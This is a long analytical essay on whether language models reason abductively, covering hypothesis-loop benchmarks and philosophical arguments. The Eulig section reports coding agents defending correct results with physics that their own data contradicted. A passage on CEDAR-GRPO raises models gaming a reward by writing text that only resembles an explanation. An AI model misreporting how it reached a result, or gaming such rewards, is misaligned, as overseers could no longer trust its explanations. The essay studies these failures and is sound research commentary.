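### One score for three stages

Outside mathematics, an agent usually has several jobs to do before it reaches an answer. He and Chen sort these jobs into Peirce's three stages of abduction, deduction and induction. Researchers who report only how often a loop ends with the right hypothesis give one number for all three stages.

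Suppose an agent has a 0.8 chance of success at each of three successive stages: proposing the right hypothesis, deriving the right prediction, and interpreting the result correctly. It succeeds overall 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. Another agent, with chances of 0.55, 0.95 and 0.98, also succeeds 51% of the time, though it is much worse at proposing hypotheses, the only one of the three stages that Peirce called abduction. Real loops have several rounds, which makes it even harder to infer an agent's ability at each stage from its overall score.

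Deduction can be the weak stage of the loop. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, which He and Chen describe, models applied factual rules almost perfectly but did far worse with rules that contradict the facts. An agent with this weakness might propose a true but surprising hypothesis, derive the wrong prediction from it and then discard the hypothesis.

The language model does not always carry out all three stages itself. In HtT and HypoGeniC, two systems covered in the survey, the model proposes the hypotheses, but an external algorithm validates them by comparing their predictions with known answers. In a detective game by Xu and colleagues, a separately trained program collects the clues and the model only interprets them.

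Revising a hypothesis can involve induction or abduction, and a test that only counts revisions would count both. Suppose someone believes that all swans are white after seeing 99 white ones, and then sees a black one. If they weaken their belief to "almost all swans are white", He and Chen call this induction, because only their confidence has changed. If they instead propose that a swan's colour depends on its habitat, this is abduction, because they have a new explanation.

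### A loop over a knowledge graph

Gao and colleagues' system, HypoAgent, is a loop with precisely defined parts, so it is clear what each part does. It works on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, such as "drug A interacts with drug B". Given a set of observed entities, HypoAgent searches for a hypothesis in the form of a logical query that returns exactly that set. For example, for a set of 13 drugs, it might propose "drugs that interact with both X and Y".

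The score is the Jaccard similarity between the query's answers *A* and the observations *O*, which is the number of entities in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(*A*, *O*) = |*A* ∩ *O*| / |*A* ∪ *O*|

Suppose the observations are drugs a, b, c and d, and the query returns b, c, d, e and f. Three drugs are in both sets and six are in at least one, so the score is 3/6 = 0.5. A revised query that returns a, b, c, d and e scores 4/5 = 0.8.

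A small neural network, trained for this task, writes the first query, and a program runs it on the graph. If the score is below 0.95, the language model diagnoses the problem. It uses one tool to split the query into fragments and count how many observed entities each fragment returns, and another to search the graph around the observed entities for promising links. It then has the network write two new queries, one under the original instructions and one under updated instructions such as "include drug Z", and writes a third itself. The system ranks the candidates first by whether they meet the user's conditions and then by score, and keeps the best so far. It stops when a query reaches 0.95 or after three rounds.

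In one case with 13 observed drugs, the first query scored 0.231. The search found a drug that the query hadn't mentioned, and the language model gave the network a hint to include it. The network paired it with another drug, and the new query returned exactly the 13 observed drugs and scored 1.000. The language model's own rewrite, which combined the newly found drug with one from the original query, scored only 0.083. The language model's hint was useful, but the network found the right combination. A one-line rule could have supplied the same hint, because the drug was the top search result.

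It is doubtful whether such queries explain anything. In another case the observations were five footballers, and the improved query, which amounted to "players on a list of Iranian football transfers from the winter of 2011–12", described them without explaining anything about them. Gao and colleagues give full marks to any query that returns the right set, so the score can't distinguish an explanation from a description that happens to fit.

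HypoAgent's checker is imperfect. During a run, the agent has access to only about 80% of the graph's links, and the test cases were chosen so that even the reference query misses some of the observed entities on this partial graph. The right query can therefore fall short of the threshold, and a wrong one that happens to fit the partial graph better can replace it. The final scores come from the full graph.

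The table gives the average scores on two biomedical graphs, BioKG and PharmKG8k, and one general-knowledge graph, DBpedia50. HypoAgent uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its language model here.

| Method | BioKG | PharmKG8k | DBpedia50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic search | 0.420 | 0.495 | 0.460 |
| Free-form agent with the diagnostic tools | 0.224 | 0.216 | 0.409 |
| Free-form agent with the tools and a trained generator | 0.718 | 0.595 | 0.839 |
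| Trained generator, one attempt | 0.718 | 0.633 | 0.781 |
| Trained generator, best of *k* attempts | 0.758 | 0.704 | 0.810 |
| HypoAgent | 0.885 | 0.826 | 0.945 |

The one-attempt scores show that a good first guess doesn't explain HypoAgent's whole result, but they also show how well a system can do without revision. Symbolic search looks mechanically for the best-fitting query, and its low scores show that this kind of search isn't enough. The free-form agent, a language model that uses the diagnostic tools in whatever order it chooses, does worst of all, so a language model with good tools isn't enough either. Adding the trained generator helps it a great deal but still leaves it behind HypoAgent, so how the loop organises the work must matter too.

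The most important comparison for judging revision is with best-of-*k* sampling, which draws *k* independent hypotheses, where *k* is HypoAgent's maximum number of rounds. HypoAgent beats it by 0.12 to 0.14. Gao and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from guided refinement rather than repeated sampling, but they acknowledge that *k* matches the number of rounds, not candidates, and each round can produce three candidates. On DBpedia50, HypoAgent called its generator only 1.76 times per case on average, so extra guesses probably don't explain the whole gap. They may explain part of it, because the cases with a bad first guess presumably used the most attempts and had the most to gain.

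The study did not run the same loop with a fixed rule in place of the language model, such as one that always passes the top search result to the generator. Without that comparison, the results can't show how much of the improvement depends on the model's reasoning about what went wrong.

### Right results with the wrong physics

HypoAgent's score at least applies to the hypothesis itself. In much of science, an agent reports a result and an explanation for it, and checking the result may not test the explanation. In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave coding agents a simulated light detector in ice and asked whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. Eulig already had a good measure for this, the share of an event's photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first one. This share is higher for muons because light from one short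 stretch of a muon's straight track travels directly to the detector.

Eulig ran 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6, using four prompts that gave different amounts of help, and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. An episode counts as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if the result holds up on the agent's own data, but the agent defends it with physics that the data contradict or with a general claim that goes beyond what it tested. This happened in four of the 20 Claude episodes and three of the eight Gemini ones. The conference abstract of *Position* gives four of eight for Gemini, but the full paper counts one of those as an ordinary failure because the agent claimed almost complete separation when its method did barely better than chance.

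Three of the Claude cases came from the prompt that gave no hints. These agents computed the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's own time span, rather than in a fixed window. At 10 metres this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents wrongly concluded that electrons, which produce a compact shower of particles, give a sharper burst of early light. Muons give the sharper burst. On the same events, the share of photons within the first nanosecond was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. Electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so a few late photons stretched the time span and left most of the light in its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only about four photons per event, the difference disappeared.

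In the other Claude case, the prompt falsely stated that electrons produce more early light. The agent rejected this on the evidence, as did the other four agents given the same prompt. The Claude agent then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and argued that the geometry of a muon's track produces a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds. But at 10 metres, its own table showed a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons.

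Some of these agents may well have reasoned abductively. A compact shower would explain a burst of early light, and Peirce never required an abductive conclusion to be true. The three agents that got the early light wrong hadn't computed the number that would have refuted their explanation. The agent that claimed a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds already had figures that contradicted it, so its error is harder to excuse. In all four cases the result held up, so checking only the result would not have revealed that the explanation was wrong.

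Eulig claims only that this failure occurs, not that it is common. The study covers one simulation and five Claude episodes per prompt, and Eulig alone classified the episodes after they finished. The classification also relies on the agents' final reports, which may not describe how they reached their results.

### What a fair test would control

The facts have to be unfamiliar so that the model can't simply recall them. He and Chen call for environments whose rules the model doesn't already know, with enough possible actions to let it discover them. Designers can use findings published after the model's training data ends, or invent new rules. In the simulated wet laboratory, for instance, they could make copper chloride precipitate and silver chloride dissolve. He and Chen point out that invented worlds tend to be toys. Models also have trouble applying rules that contradict what they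 know, so a low score in the altered laboratory might reflect poor deduction instead of poor abduction. Designers could check by giving the agent the new rules and asking it only for predictions.

The loop and its baseline should also get equal numbers of guesses. If a single guess has a 30% chance of being right, at least one of three independent guesses is right 66% of the time, and at least one of ten is right 97% of the time. A loop that tries ten candidates therefore has to beat ten independent guesses, with the same number of calls to the checker. A stricter test would keep the loop but give the agent feedback from a different problem. If its score didn't fall, the agent wasn't using the feedback.

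Testing under changed conditions checks the explanation as well as the result. Eulig proposes using the agent's explanation to predict the direction of a difference in a setting the agent didn't use to support it, then comparing the prediction with data from that setting. This check flagged four of the seven cases, including the claim about a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds. To flag the other three, Eulig had to compute the known good measure, which a researcher wouldn't have in a genuine discovery. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so catching all seven is weak evidence of how many new cases they would catch. A wrong explanation can also pass the first check if it happens to predict the right direction.

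Designers need to score revisions separately from first guesses to expose an agent that guesses well but never revises. They could start each run with a wrong hypothesis, which rules out a lucky first guess, and give credit only when the agent's revision beats a fresh guess made without the test results. In a related analysis of recorded runs, Gao and colleagues removed every candidate that came from updated instructions and selected the best of the rest. The final score fell in 44% of cases on BioKG, 53% on PharmKG8k and 34% on DBpedia50. Some runs should instead start with a true hypothesis and a misleading test result, because an agent that abandons every hypothesis at the first setback isn't weighing the evidence either.

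## Whether a language model performs abduction or only imitates it

All of these tests check whether a language model reasoned abductively, on the assumption that it could. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that current models have a stochastic core, meaning that they work by chance and statistics, and only appear to reason abductively.

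Floridi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model answers that cold weakens the battery and thickens engine oil, and that the battery is the most likely cause. A mechanic might say the same thing, and the answer has the form of an inference to the best explanation, since it offers two explanations and chooses between them. Floridi and colleagues say that the model is only stringing together probable sentences about car trouble. It finishes by naming the most likely cause because people who write such explanations often do.

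They don't number the steps of their argument, but it comes to roughly this:

1. A language model produces text by sampling from associations that it learned from other text.
2. A system that does only this has no concept of truth, doesn't connect words with the things they stand for, and can't check an explanation against the world.
3. Abduction requires these abilities.
4. Therefore, a language model doesn't perform abduction.

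They say that language models appear to reason abductively because people were reasoning when they wrote the training text, and because chat interfaces encourage users to read the output as reasoning.

Few people would dispute the first premise as a description of how the software runs, but it is less clear that the second follows from it. The conclusion depends heavily on the third, and Floridi and colleagues give no separate argument for it.

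### What next-token sampling rules out

Random sampling can't be what prevents a language model from reasoning. An operator can remove the randomness by making the software choose the most probable token every time, and nobody thinks this turns the model into a reasoner. If the model isn't reasoning, it must be because it relies on learned associations.

But a system can have more than one true description. Floridi and colleagues give an example themselves, in a passage about chance. Jones tosses a coin every morning and wears a suit only if it lands heads. Anyone who knows about the coin can predict his clothes completely, though they look random to everyone else. Similarly, a physiologist could describe a chemist's brain entirely in terms of ions crossing cell membranes, without mentioning lead, and the chemist would still have inferred that the bottle contains lead. So describing a language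 model as sampling the next token doesn't rule out that it also infers the cause from the evidence.

It also doesn't specify where the probabilities come from. Suppose a text describes a white precipitate that stayed solid in hot water and turned black in ammonia, and breaks off after "so the metal is". A good predictor has to give "mercury" a high probability, and switch to "silver" if the solid dissolved in ammonia instead. A memorised table of reactions would be enough to get these metals right. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom the philosopher Paul Thagard quotes in *AI Boom or Doom?* (2026), therefore goes too far when he concludes that training a system to predict the next word really well forces it to understand what people are saying. But the first premise is true whether the model works out the explanation from the evidence or looks it up.

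Some critics think Floridi and colleagues concede too much by comparing models to abductive reasoners. Floridi and colleagues reply that the comparison is only an analogy. They say the model does perform an inference, but a purely statistical one about which word comes next, and that its results can match those of reasoning because the statistics of human writing contain patterns of reasoning. This is a large concession, because if the match also holds for evidence that nobody has written about before, it is hard to say what the statistical inference lacks.

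The fact that a language model samples tokens probably can't settle whether it performs abduction, because a model with internal components specific to abduction would sample tokens too. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of work on abduction in language models, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) list the lack of knowledge about internal mechanisms as one of the field's main gaps. They want researchers to look for the circuits, or groups of connected components in the network, that distinguish abduction from other kinds of inference.

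### Whether a guess has to be checked

Floridi and colleagues are right that a model on its own can't test an explanation, but whether this matters depends on the kind of abduction. They define weak abduction as generating a hypothesis without strong commitment to it, and that definition doesn't include a test.

Floridi and colleagues also seem unsure whether models meet this standard. In another example, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee. The model suggests that Bob slipped on the coffee, or perhaps fainted and dropped the cup, and it favours slipping. They write that this answer "clearly shows weak abduction", although they say in their abstract that models produce such answers without any abductive reasoning. They presumably mean that the answer only has the form of a weak abduction. But if weak abduction is just proposing a plausible hypothesis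 without committing to it, it's unclear what genuine weak abduction would require beyond producing such an answer.

Peirce left testing to the later stages of inquiry, so by his standards an untested guess can be a complete abduction. *Abductive Computational Systems* (Sood, Grace and colleagues, 2025) also assigns verification to inference to the best explanation rather than to abduction. It cites Dov Gabbay and John Woods, who call abduction "ignorance-preserving" because someone who has formed a hypothesis still doesn't know whether it is true, but now has a reasoned basis for acting. In this respect, a model that suggests lead but can't test for it is no worse off than a chemist who has just had the same idea and hasn't tested it yet.

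Even strong abduction, which accepts the best explanation as true or probably true, doesn't always involve a new test. Floridi and colleagues introduce it with an example in which a laptop is missing and there are footprints by the window. A burglar may have taken the laptop, or a friend may have borrowed it and left through the window. A broken lock would favour the burglar. The reasoner compares the two explanations with the evidence already available and doesn't run an experiment.

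The Peirce scholar Frederik Stjernfelt raises a better objection in a December 2024 message to the Peirce-L mailing list. He writes that language models can't identify which of their claims are guesses, and can't test them. He has no doubt that deep learning uses abductions, and compares them to his own guesses when his wife is late, such as that work held her up or that she met a friend in the street. Others on the list disagreed. Mike Bergman thought that abduction in Peirce's sense was missing, because the systems he used didn't come up with new hypotheses themselves.

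Stjernfelt's criticism of unmarked guesses is fair on Peirce's own terms, since Peirce said that abduction asserts its conclusion only conjecturally. Floridi and colleagues describe a similar fault, over-abduction, in which a model offers an explanation when a person might say that more information is needed. Models don't always do this, though. The model in the car example gave two possibilities and called one of them "most likely". And even a reasoner who is too sure of a hypothesis may have arrived at it by abduction.

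### The functional view

On a functional view, an inference is abductive if the reasoner forms a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence and gives it up when the evidence counts against it, whether the reasoner runs on neurons or computer chips. Thagard (2024) defends this view for chatbots. In *Can ChatGPT Make Explanatory Inferences?*, he defines explanatory inference as creating and evaluating hypotheses that provide explanations. He tested ChatGPT on a set of benchmarks and concluded that it does both in many domains, though only with words and images.

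In *AI Boom or Doom?*, a draft of a book that MIT Press will publish in February 2027 as *Boom or Doom?*, Thagard argues that models have representations, which he defines as structures or processes that stand for something. The trained network as a whole can represent things, as a brain can, even though no single number in the network or synapse in the brain stands for anything.

Later in the same chapter, Thagard imagines a critic who tells him that ChatGPT's fluency has fooled him and that the program only fakes inferences. He first answers an argument that Noam Chomsky and two colleagues made in the *New York Times*. They had argued that machine learning can describe and predict but can't explain, because explaining requires saying what would have happened otherwise. Their example was an apple that falls when someone lets go of it. Thagard asked GPT-4 what would happen if there were no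 gravity, and it answered that the apple wouldn't fall, because no force would pull it down.

Thagard also repeated a test that the psychologist Alison Gopnik devised for children, who have to work out which objects are "blickets" from which ones set off a machine. Gopnik and her colleagues had found that LaMDA, an earlier Google model, failed it. Thagard changed the word to "gooble" so that ChatGPT couldn't look up the answer, and it correctly picked out the gooble.

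These results refute the claim that models can't give such answers. They are much weaker evidence against the view of Floridi and colleagues, who expect good answers and explain them by the training text. Many physics books, for example, discuss falling objects and gravity. Replacing "blicket" with "gooble" hides the puzzle's name but not its structure, which a model might recognise. Thagard also cites ChatGPT's account of how it solved the puzzle, including its statement that it hadn't used Bayesian probabilities. Like a trace, that account may not describe what the network did.

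The functional view gives the better account of understanding. Thagard takes understanding to mean connecting something with what one already knows, applying it in new situations, generalising from it and explaining it to others. It comes in degrees, and he thinks models already have a fair amount. Anyone who thinks understanding requires more, such as conscious experience, needs to explain what difference that makes to abduction. If two chemists form the same hypotheses from the same observations and revise them in the same way, it seems odd to say that only one is reasoning because only one has the feeling of understanding.

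### Words and the things they stand for

Floridi and colleagues suggest that language models lack direct experience of cause and effect, such as pushing a cup off a table and seeing it fall. They contrast people, who see smoke and infer that there is a fire in the world, with a model that receives the word "smoke" and produces the word "fire". They grant that the model has learned the causal relation between the two as a linguistic association, and that this is often enough to imitate human causal reasoning.

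Thagard replies that much human knowledge is second-hand too. He has never been to India, but he has a good idea of the Taj Mahal from reading about it. Stevan Harnad, who works on how symbols get their meaning, would reject the comparison. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), he argues that people can learn from descriptions only because they have already learned some categories through their senses and actions. Thagard has presumably seen other domes and touched marble. A model trained only on text has no such foundation, and Harnad thinks it would need a robot's ability to sense and act to gain one.

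Harnad is probably right that Thagard's case isn't parallel, but that doesn't show that abduction needs a foundation in experience. An agent might know lead chloride only through text and still infer lead from the right observations for the right reason. Missing experience could make its hypotheses worse, for instance in problems that depend on physical details people seldom write down, but that affects how good its abductions are.

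Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models are structurally incapable of the abductive leap that produced general relativity. When Einstein began work on the theory, Newton's account of gravity had only one known anomaly, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers blamed it on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. According to Zahavy, Einstein got his starting assumptions, such as the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, from thought experiments grounded in physical sensation. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly have derived the theory from those assumptions. He counts proving theorems as deduction, so AI proofs of open conjectures don't refute his argument.

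This argument concerns a very rare kind of abduction. Proposing the planet Vulcan was also an abduction, of the same kind that had found Neptune, but it turned out to be wrong. Hardly any physicist in 1907 could have made Einstein's leap, yet they all reasoned abductively. The history also doesn't show that imagined sensation is the only way to make that leap. Zahavy doesn't think machines in general are incapable of making it, since he proposes giving AI systems physically consistent world models, which simulate how things behave.

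### Whether tools are part of the reasoner

Floridi and colleagues anticipate the obvious objection to the second premise, which is that an agent in a hypothesis loop can use a burner and a bottle of ammonia to check its explanation against the world, even though the model alone can't. They write that models don't validate their explanations unless other systems augment them, "which only proves the point". They say the same about any future model with a built-in "abduction engine", because if genuine abduction requires an addition, then the model itself wasn't doing it. They compare this to arithmetic, where developers give models calculators because the models themselves are unreliable.

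The comparison works for some tools. A calculator does the arithmetic for its user, and if an agent passed its observations to a diagnostic program and copied its answer, the program would have done the abduction. HypoAgent, the loop over a knowledge graph, sometimes comes close to this because a separately trained network writes most of its candidate queries.

The ammonia turns the solid black, and the tool reports the colour. Only the model, in that loop, can infer mercury(I) from the black solid. Before the test, the model lacked an observation, which is different from lacking the ability to reason from one.

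Like a language model, a chemist can't identify an unknown ion without observations, and may need reagents, a flame test and a colleague to suggest a candidate such as thallium. Floridi and colleagues list the safeguards that protect people from their own bad explanations: new evidence, experiments, logical scrutiny, debates and "even LLMs themselves". Most of these come from outside the person reasoning. Semmelweis needed records of the deaths in two wards, but it would be strange to conclude that he wasn't reasoning. So a model's need for other systems doesn't by itself show that it isn't reasoning.

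They could reply that people decide to use instruments and know why, whereas a scaffold imposes them on the model. This is partly right, since HypoAgent's scaffold, for instance, determines when the search stops. But the agent with the metal ion chooses each test itself, and laboratories also impose checks on scientists who might prefer to skip them.

A more important difference is that the chemist remembers. Floridi and colleagues write that models perform "prior predictive sampling", which means generating what one would expect before seeing the data, and that they have no external feedback to revise those expectations. This isn't quite right within a run of a loop, because the history already includes the ammonia result when the model writes its next output. But the network's parameters don't change, so the result is lost when the run ends unless the scaffold saves it. Thagard accepts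 that models can't quickly correct themselves by changing their parameters.

The loop may also supply a trigger for abduction, which a model on its own lacks. Sood and colleagues divide abductive systems into four components: a trigger, a store of knowledge, a method for producing hypotheses and a way of evaluating them. For Peirce, the trigger is surprise. Most of the creative systems Sood and colleagues reviewed have no such trigger. One starts when a user finishes drawing a set of rectangles, much as a chatbot starts when somebody sends a message. In a loop, a failed prediction can trigger the search for a new hypothesis, as Peirce's account requires.

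Philosophers have argued for decades about whether tools can be part of a mind. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory, and argued that the notebook is part of his mind. Someone who agrees may say that the whole agent, including its tools, does the reasoning, while someone who disagrees will credit the model only with the steps it carries out. They can still agree about which component did what, and much of the dispute disappears if they use "the model" and "the agent" as distinct terms.

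### What an experiment could decide

Two people could agree about everything that happened in a run and still disagree about whether it was abduction, because definitions of abduction differ. Sood and colleagues leave inference to the best explanation out of theirs. Salimi and colleagues include choosing the best hypothesis, and trace the confusion to Peirce, who described abduction both as forming a hypothesis and as choosing one. No experiment will settle which definition to use, or whether "understanding" should include experience.

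An experiment can test whether an agent's hypotheses change when relevant evidence changes and stay the same when irrelevant details change. Suppose a sample may contain silver, lead, both or neither, each with an independent probability of 0.3, and that a white precipitate appears if at least one of them is present. The chance of a precipitate is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so once it appears, the probability of silver rises to 0.3/0.51, or about 0.59. If a further test shows that the sample contains lead, which is enough to explain the precipitate, the probability of silver falls back to 0.3. An irrelevant detail, such as whether the chemist is left-handed, should not affect the probability of silver.

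*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues) compares people with four language models on problems in which two causes share an effect. The models varied a great deal, and GPT-3.5's judgements were often nonsensical. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) uses Elenchos, a task closer to scientific practice, in which a model has to infer the hidden hypothesis behind the behaviour it observes.

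Developers can also train models to make their answers depend on the evidence in the right way. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) rewards a model for a correct answer, for covering the evidence, and for reasoning in the right direction between evidence and explanation, which shows that researchers can score such properties. But a model might earn some of the reward by learning to write text that looks more like an explanation, which Floridi and colleagues say models already do. Changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes accordingly is a better test than grading how the explanation reads.

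Floridi and colleagues make a prediction that such tests could check. They compare a model to a student who has seen many worked solutions and can solve new problems in the same format. If a puzzle has a twist unlike anything in the training text, they say, people can adapt but the model may fail. Elsewhere, though, their argument is hard to prove wrong. When a model outperforms people at a reasoning task, they suggest that its training data may have included many similar examples. To the objection that models' explanations are often incoherent, they reply that newer models are more coherent because they capture more of the regularities in human language.

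In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel argues that claims about models deriving new science aren't properly scientific because nobody can refute them. One reason is that outsiders can't search the training data to check whether a finding was new. Mossel is criticizing enthusiasts, but nobody can refute the sceptics either when they suggest, without access to the data, that a model succeeded because it had seen something similar. Tests with invented rules help, because a model can't have read about those rules.

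Researchers could also test the second premise by finding the pattern of activity in the network that corresponds to the agent's current candidate and changing it from lead to silver without altering the text. If the agent then chose the ammonia instead of the hot water, it would be hard to maintain that the model was only imitating how chemists write.

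## How well models propose and choose explanations

Most researchers test abduction by giving a model some observations and scoring the explanation it returns. Few have studied the internal processes behind it. Salimi and colleagues reviewed more than 60 papers for their survey *Wiring the 'Why'* and found that researchers use the same name for different tests. Some have the model choose from a list of explanations, and others have it write its own. The survey proposes dividing abduction into two stages, generation and selection.

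Proposing explanations and choosing between them need separate tests, because a wrong answer to an open question doesn't show which step failed. A model may recognise the right explanation on a list but never think of it without help, or it may think of it and then prefer a worse one.

This line of testing began in 2020 with ART, a dataset of very short stories whose items work for both stages. In one item, the narrator's wife has a public holiday off, and the couple later spend a relaxing evening on the couch. For selection, the model has to say which of two events better explains how the day led to the evening:

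1. The couple spent the day cycling at a lake.
2. They had no time to do anything.

The first explanation is better. In the generation task, the model gets the same two observations without the list and has to write what happened between them.

### Choosing is easier than proposing

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tests eight language models on the two stages separately. Its 27 datasets come from ten domains, including medicine, cybersecurity, formal logic and detective stories. The model gets all the evidence at once in 21 datasets, has to ask for it in five, and receives it in a fixed sequence in one.

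On ART, the models chose the right explanation 84.5% of the time on average, but produced it only 38.2% of the time. On e-CARE, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, the figures were 82.8% and 47.5%. Weak models don't account for the whole gap, since Qwen-3.5-27B, one of the larger models, scored 92% on ART's selection task and 53% on its generation task when it wrote out its reasoning.

These scores aren't directly comparable, though, because guessing gives 50% when there are two options and almost nothing in an open-ended task. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the two-option items and guesses the rest, it will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. A score of 84.5% would then mean it knows 69% of the answers, which is still far above 38.2%.

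The generation task is also scored strictly. A second language model judges each explanation against a single reference answer and gives no credit for a different cause. "They spent the day moving furniture" would explain an evening on the couch about as well as cycling does, but would score zero. The e-CARE comparison has a further problem because the dataset's original generation task gives the model both the cause and the effect and requires it to explain the link between them, rather than identify the right cause. So the gap shows that models often fail to produce the reference explanation, but they may produce good explanations more often than the scores suggest.

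A system can also select explanations well without being able to generate them. Jev, a commercial system that picks an option but writes no text, scored 86.7% on ART and 88.0% on e-CARE, about as well as the larger language models. It did much worse on long detective stories, scoring 36.0% compared with 73.3% for the best language model. Choosing between two short explanations seems to be an easy form of selection, and weighing suspects against clues scattered through a long text is closer to what a scientist does.

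Salimi and colleagues used only 50 items from each dataset, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The gap on ART is much too large to be chance, but many differences between models on a single dataset could be. The team checked samples of the judge's verdicts by hand but didn't systematically measure its accuracy. They also left out datasets that current models already solve, which lowers the averages. Four of the eight models were small enough for the team to run on its own machines, and none of the eight was its developer's strongest. The absolute scores are therefore weak evidence of what the best models can do.

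### Written reasoning

For the 21 datasets that supply all the evidence at once, the team asked each model either to answer directly or to write out its reasoning first. Written reasoning helped most where the explanation follows from a chain of premises. On one logic dataset, it raised Qwen-3.5-4B's score from 13.3% to 68.0%. It often lowered scores when a model had to propose a hypothesis more freely, as when GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 76.7% to 64.7% on proposing mechanisms in materials science. The effect also depends on the model. On another hypothesis-generation task, Gemma-4-E4B fell from 40.0% to 2.7%, while Gemini-3.8-Flash rose from 72.0% to 76.0%.

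Models tended to be less accurate when their reasoning was longer. On short inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time when its reasoning had two steps, but only 53.1% of the time when it had eight. The extra steps may not have caused the errors, because models probably write more about hard cases. Salimi and colleagues found the same decline among inputs of similar length, but such inputs can still differ a lot in difficulty. Accuracy could also be low when reasoning was very short. Gemma-4-31B scored 18.4% with one step and 78.6% with six.

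The judge also rated the content of the reasoning. For three of the larger models, reasoning that led to a correct answer used more of the observations (72%, against 61% for incorrect answers) and compared rival explanations somewhat more thoroughly. Correct and incorrect answers barely differed in whether the reasoning went from the evidence to an explanation, the order Peirce described, or started with a guess and then justified it. On a scale where 1 means evidence first, correct answers averaged 0.70 and incorrect ones 0.69.

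Sometimes a model's reasoning and answer don't match. In a mystery about a murder in a department store, GPT-5.6-Luna correctly identified a customer named Justin as "a likely suspect" but then answered with a different customer, against whom it had built no case. Salimi and colleagues also describe an opposite case, in which Gemini-3.8-Flash correctly answered Clara although its last step discussed only the other suspect, Homer. This example is less convincing because the model wrote in that step that nothing places Homer at the scene, which is a good reason to choose Clara.

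### Evidence that arrives over time

In the five interactive datasets, the model decides what to find out next, for instance by questioning a simulated patient or running diagnostic tools on a faulty cloud system. No model scored above 58% on any of these. On the cloud task the best model scored 10%, and four models scored zero.

The judge, which had the correct answer, also marked whether each question or action was relevant to that answer. Only 35% of episodes began with a relevant question or action. Of those, 39.7% ended with a correct answer, compared with 16.6% of the rest. A model that interprets a case well probably produces both better questions and better answers, so the relevant first step may not have caused the higher success rate.

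Later questions were less often relevant. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the share of relevant questions fell from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last. This is partly because hard cases tend to run longer, so they make up more of the later steps. The marking may also count some useful questions as irrelevant. For example, a doctor might usefully ask about recent travel to rule out malaria, but a judge who already knows the patient has something else might call the question irrelevant.

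The last dataset, AthenaBench, tests how well a model revises its answer separately from how well it chooses questions. The model must name the hacking group responsible for some malicious activity. Over four to six turns, it receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, including the group's motives, techniques and past incidents, and it names a group after every turn.

In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time, and that group was usually wrong. The final scores imply that only 79 episodes ended with the correct group, so at least 235 of the 314 episodes without a change repeated a wrong answer throughout. Seven episodes went from a wrong first answer to a correct last one, and two went the other way. Qwen-3.5-2B changed its answer in 48% of its episodes but never reached the correct group.

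Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence. They may be right, and agents that run their own experiments show a similar failure. But a model with little knowledge of the responsible group would also fail to recognise it, however much evidence it received. If models did much better when given all the evidence at once, that would show that receiving it in stages caused the failure. The team reports no such comparison.

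They also ran each episode only once. In all the multi-turn tasks, they turned off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum where they couldn't turn it off. Many current models normally reason before answering, and might revise more often with reasoning on.

### Several rules that fit the same data

Most of these datasets have one reference answer, but evidence often supports several explanations. Suppose an unknown rule turns 1 into 2 and 2 into 4, and a model proposes six candidates:

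| Proposed rule | Result for 1 | Result for 2 | Result for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the number | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Add the number to itself | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Raise 2 to the power of the number | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Take the next even number above it | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| "1 gives 2, and 2 gives 4" | 2 | 4 | No prediction |
| Add 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

*GEAR* (General Evaluation for Abductive Reasoning, 2025) scores a set of hypotheses like this one on three criteria, without using a reference answer. Consistency requires a hypothesis to agree with every observation, which rules out "add 1". Generalizability requires it to make predictions about new inputs, which rules out the rule that only lists the two known cases, since it is consistent but predicts nothing for 3. Diversity requires the hypotheses to differ in more than wording, so doubling a number and adding it to itself count as one. Three distinct hypotheses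 remain, and trying the unknown rule on 3 would decide between them.

These criteria don't penalise a good explanation for differing from the expected one. But they apply only to hypotheses that a computer can run as programs, and a rule can satisfy all three without explaining anything.

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses problems small enough for a program to list every hypothesis that fits the data. It measures validity (the share of proposals that fit the data), uniqueness (the share that don't repeat an earlier one) and recovery (the share of the full list that the model finds). If the three rivals above were the full list, and a model proposed doubling, adding the number to itself and powers of 2, its validity would be 100%, but its uniqueness and recovery would both be 67% because the first two proposals are the same rule.

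In one task, the model infers which variables affect which others from experiments that disturb one variable at a time. In another, it reconstructs stacks of blocks from a top view. The strongest models did very well when there were few valid hypotheses to find. GPT-5, for example, recovered 98.8% of 27 possible block structures. With 125 block structures or 160 causal graphs, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still proposed only valid hypotheses, but they recovered just 58% to 79% of the full set.

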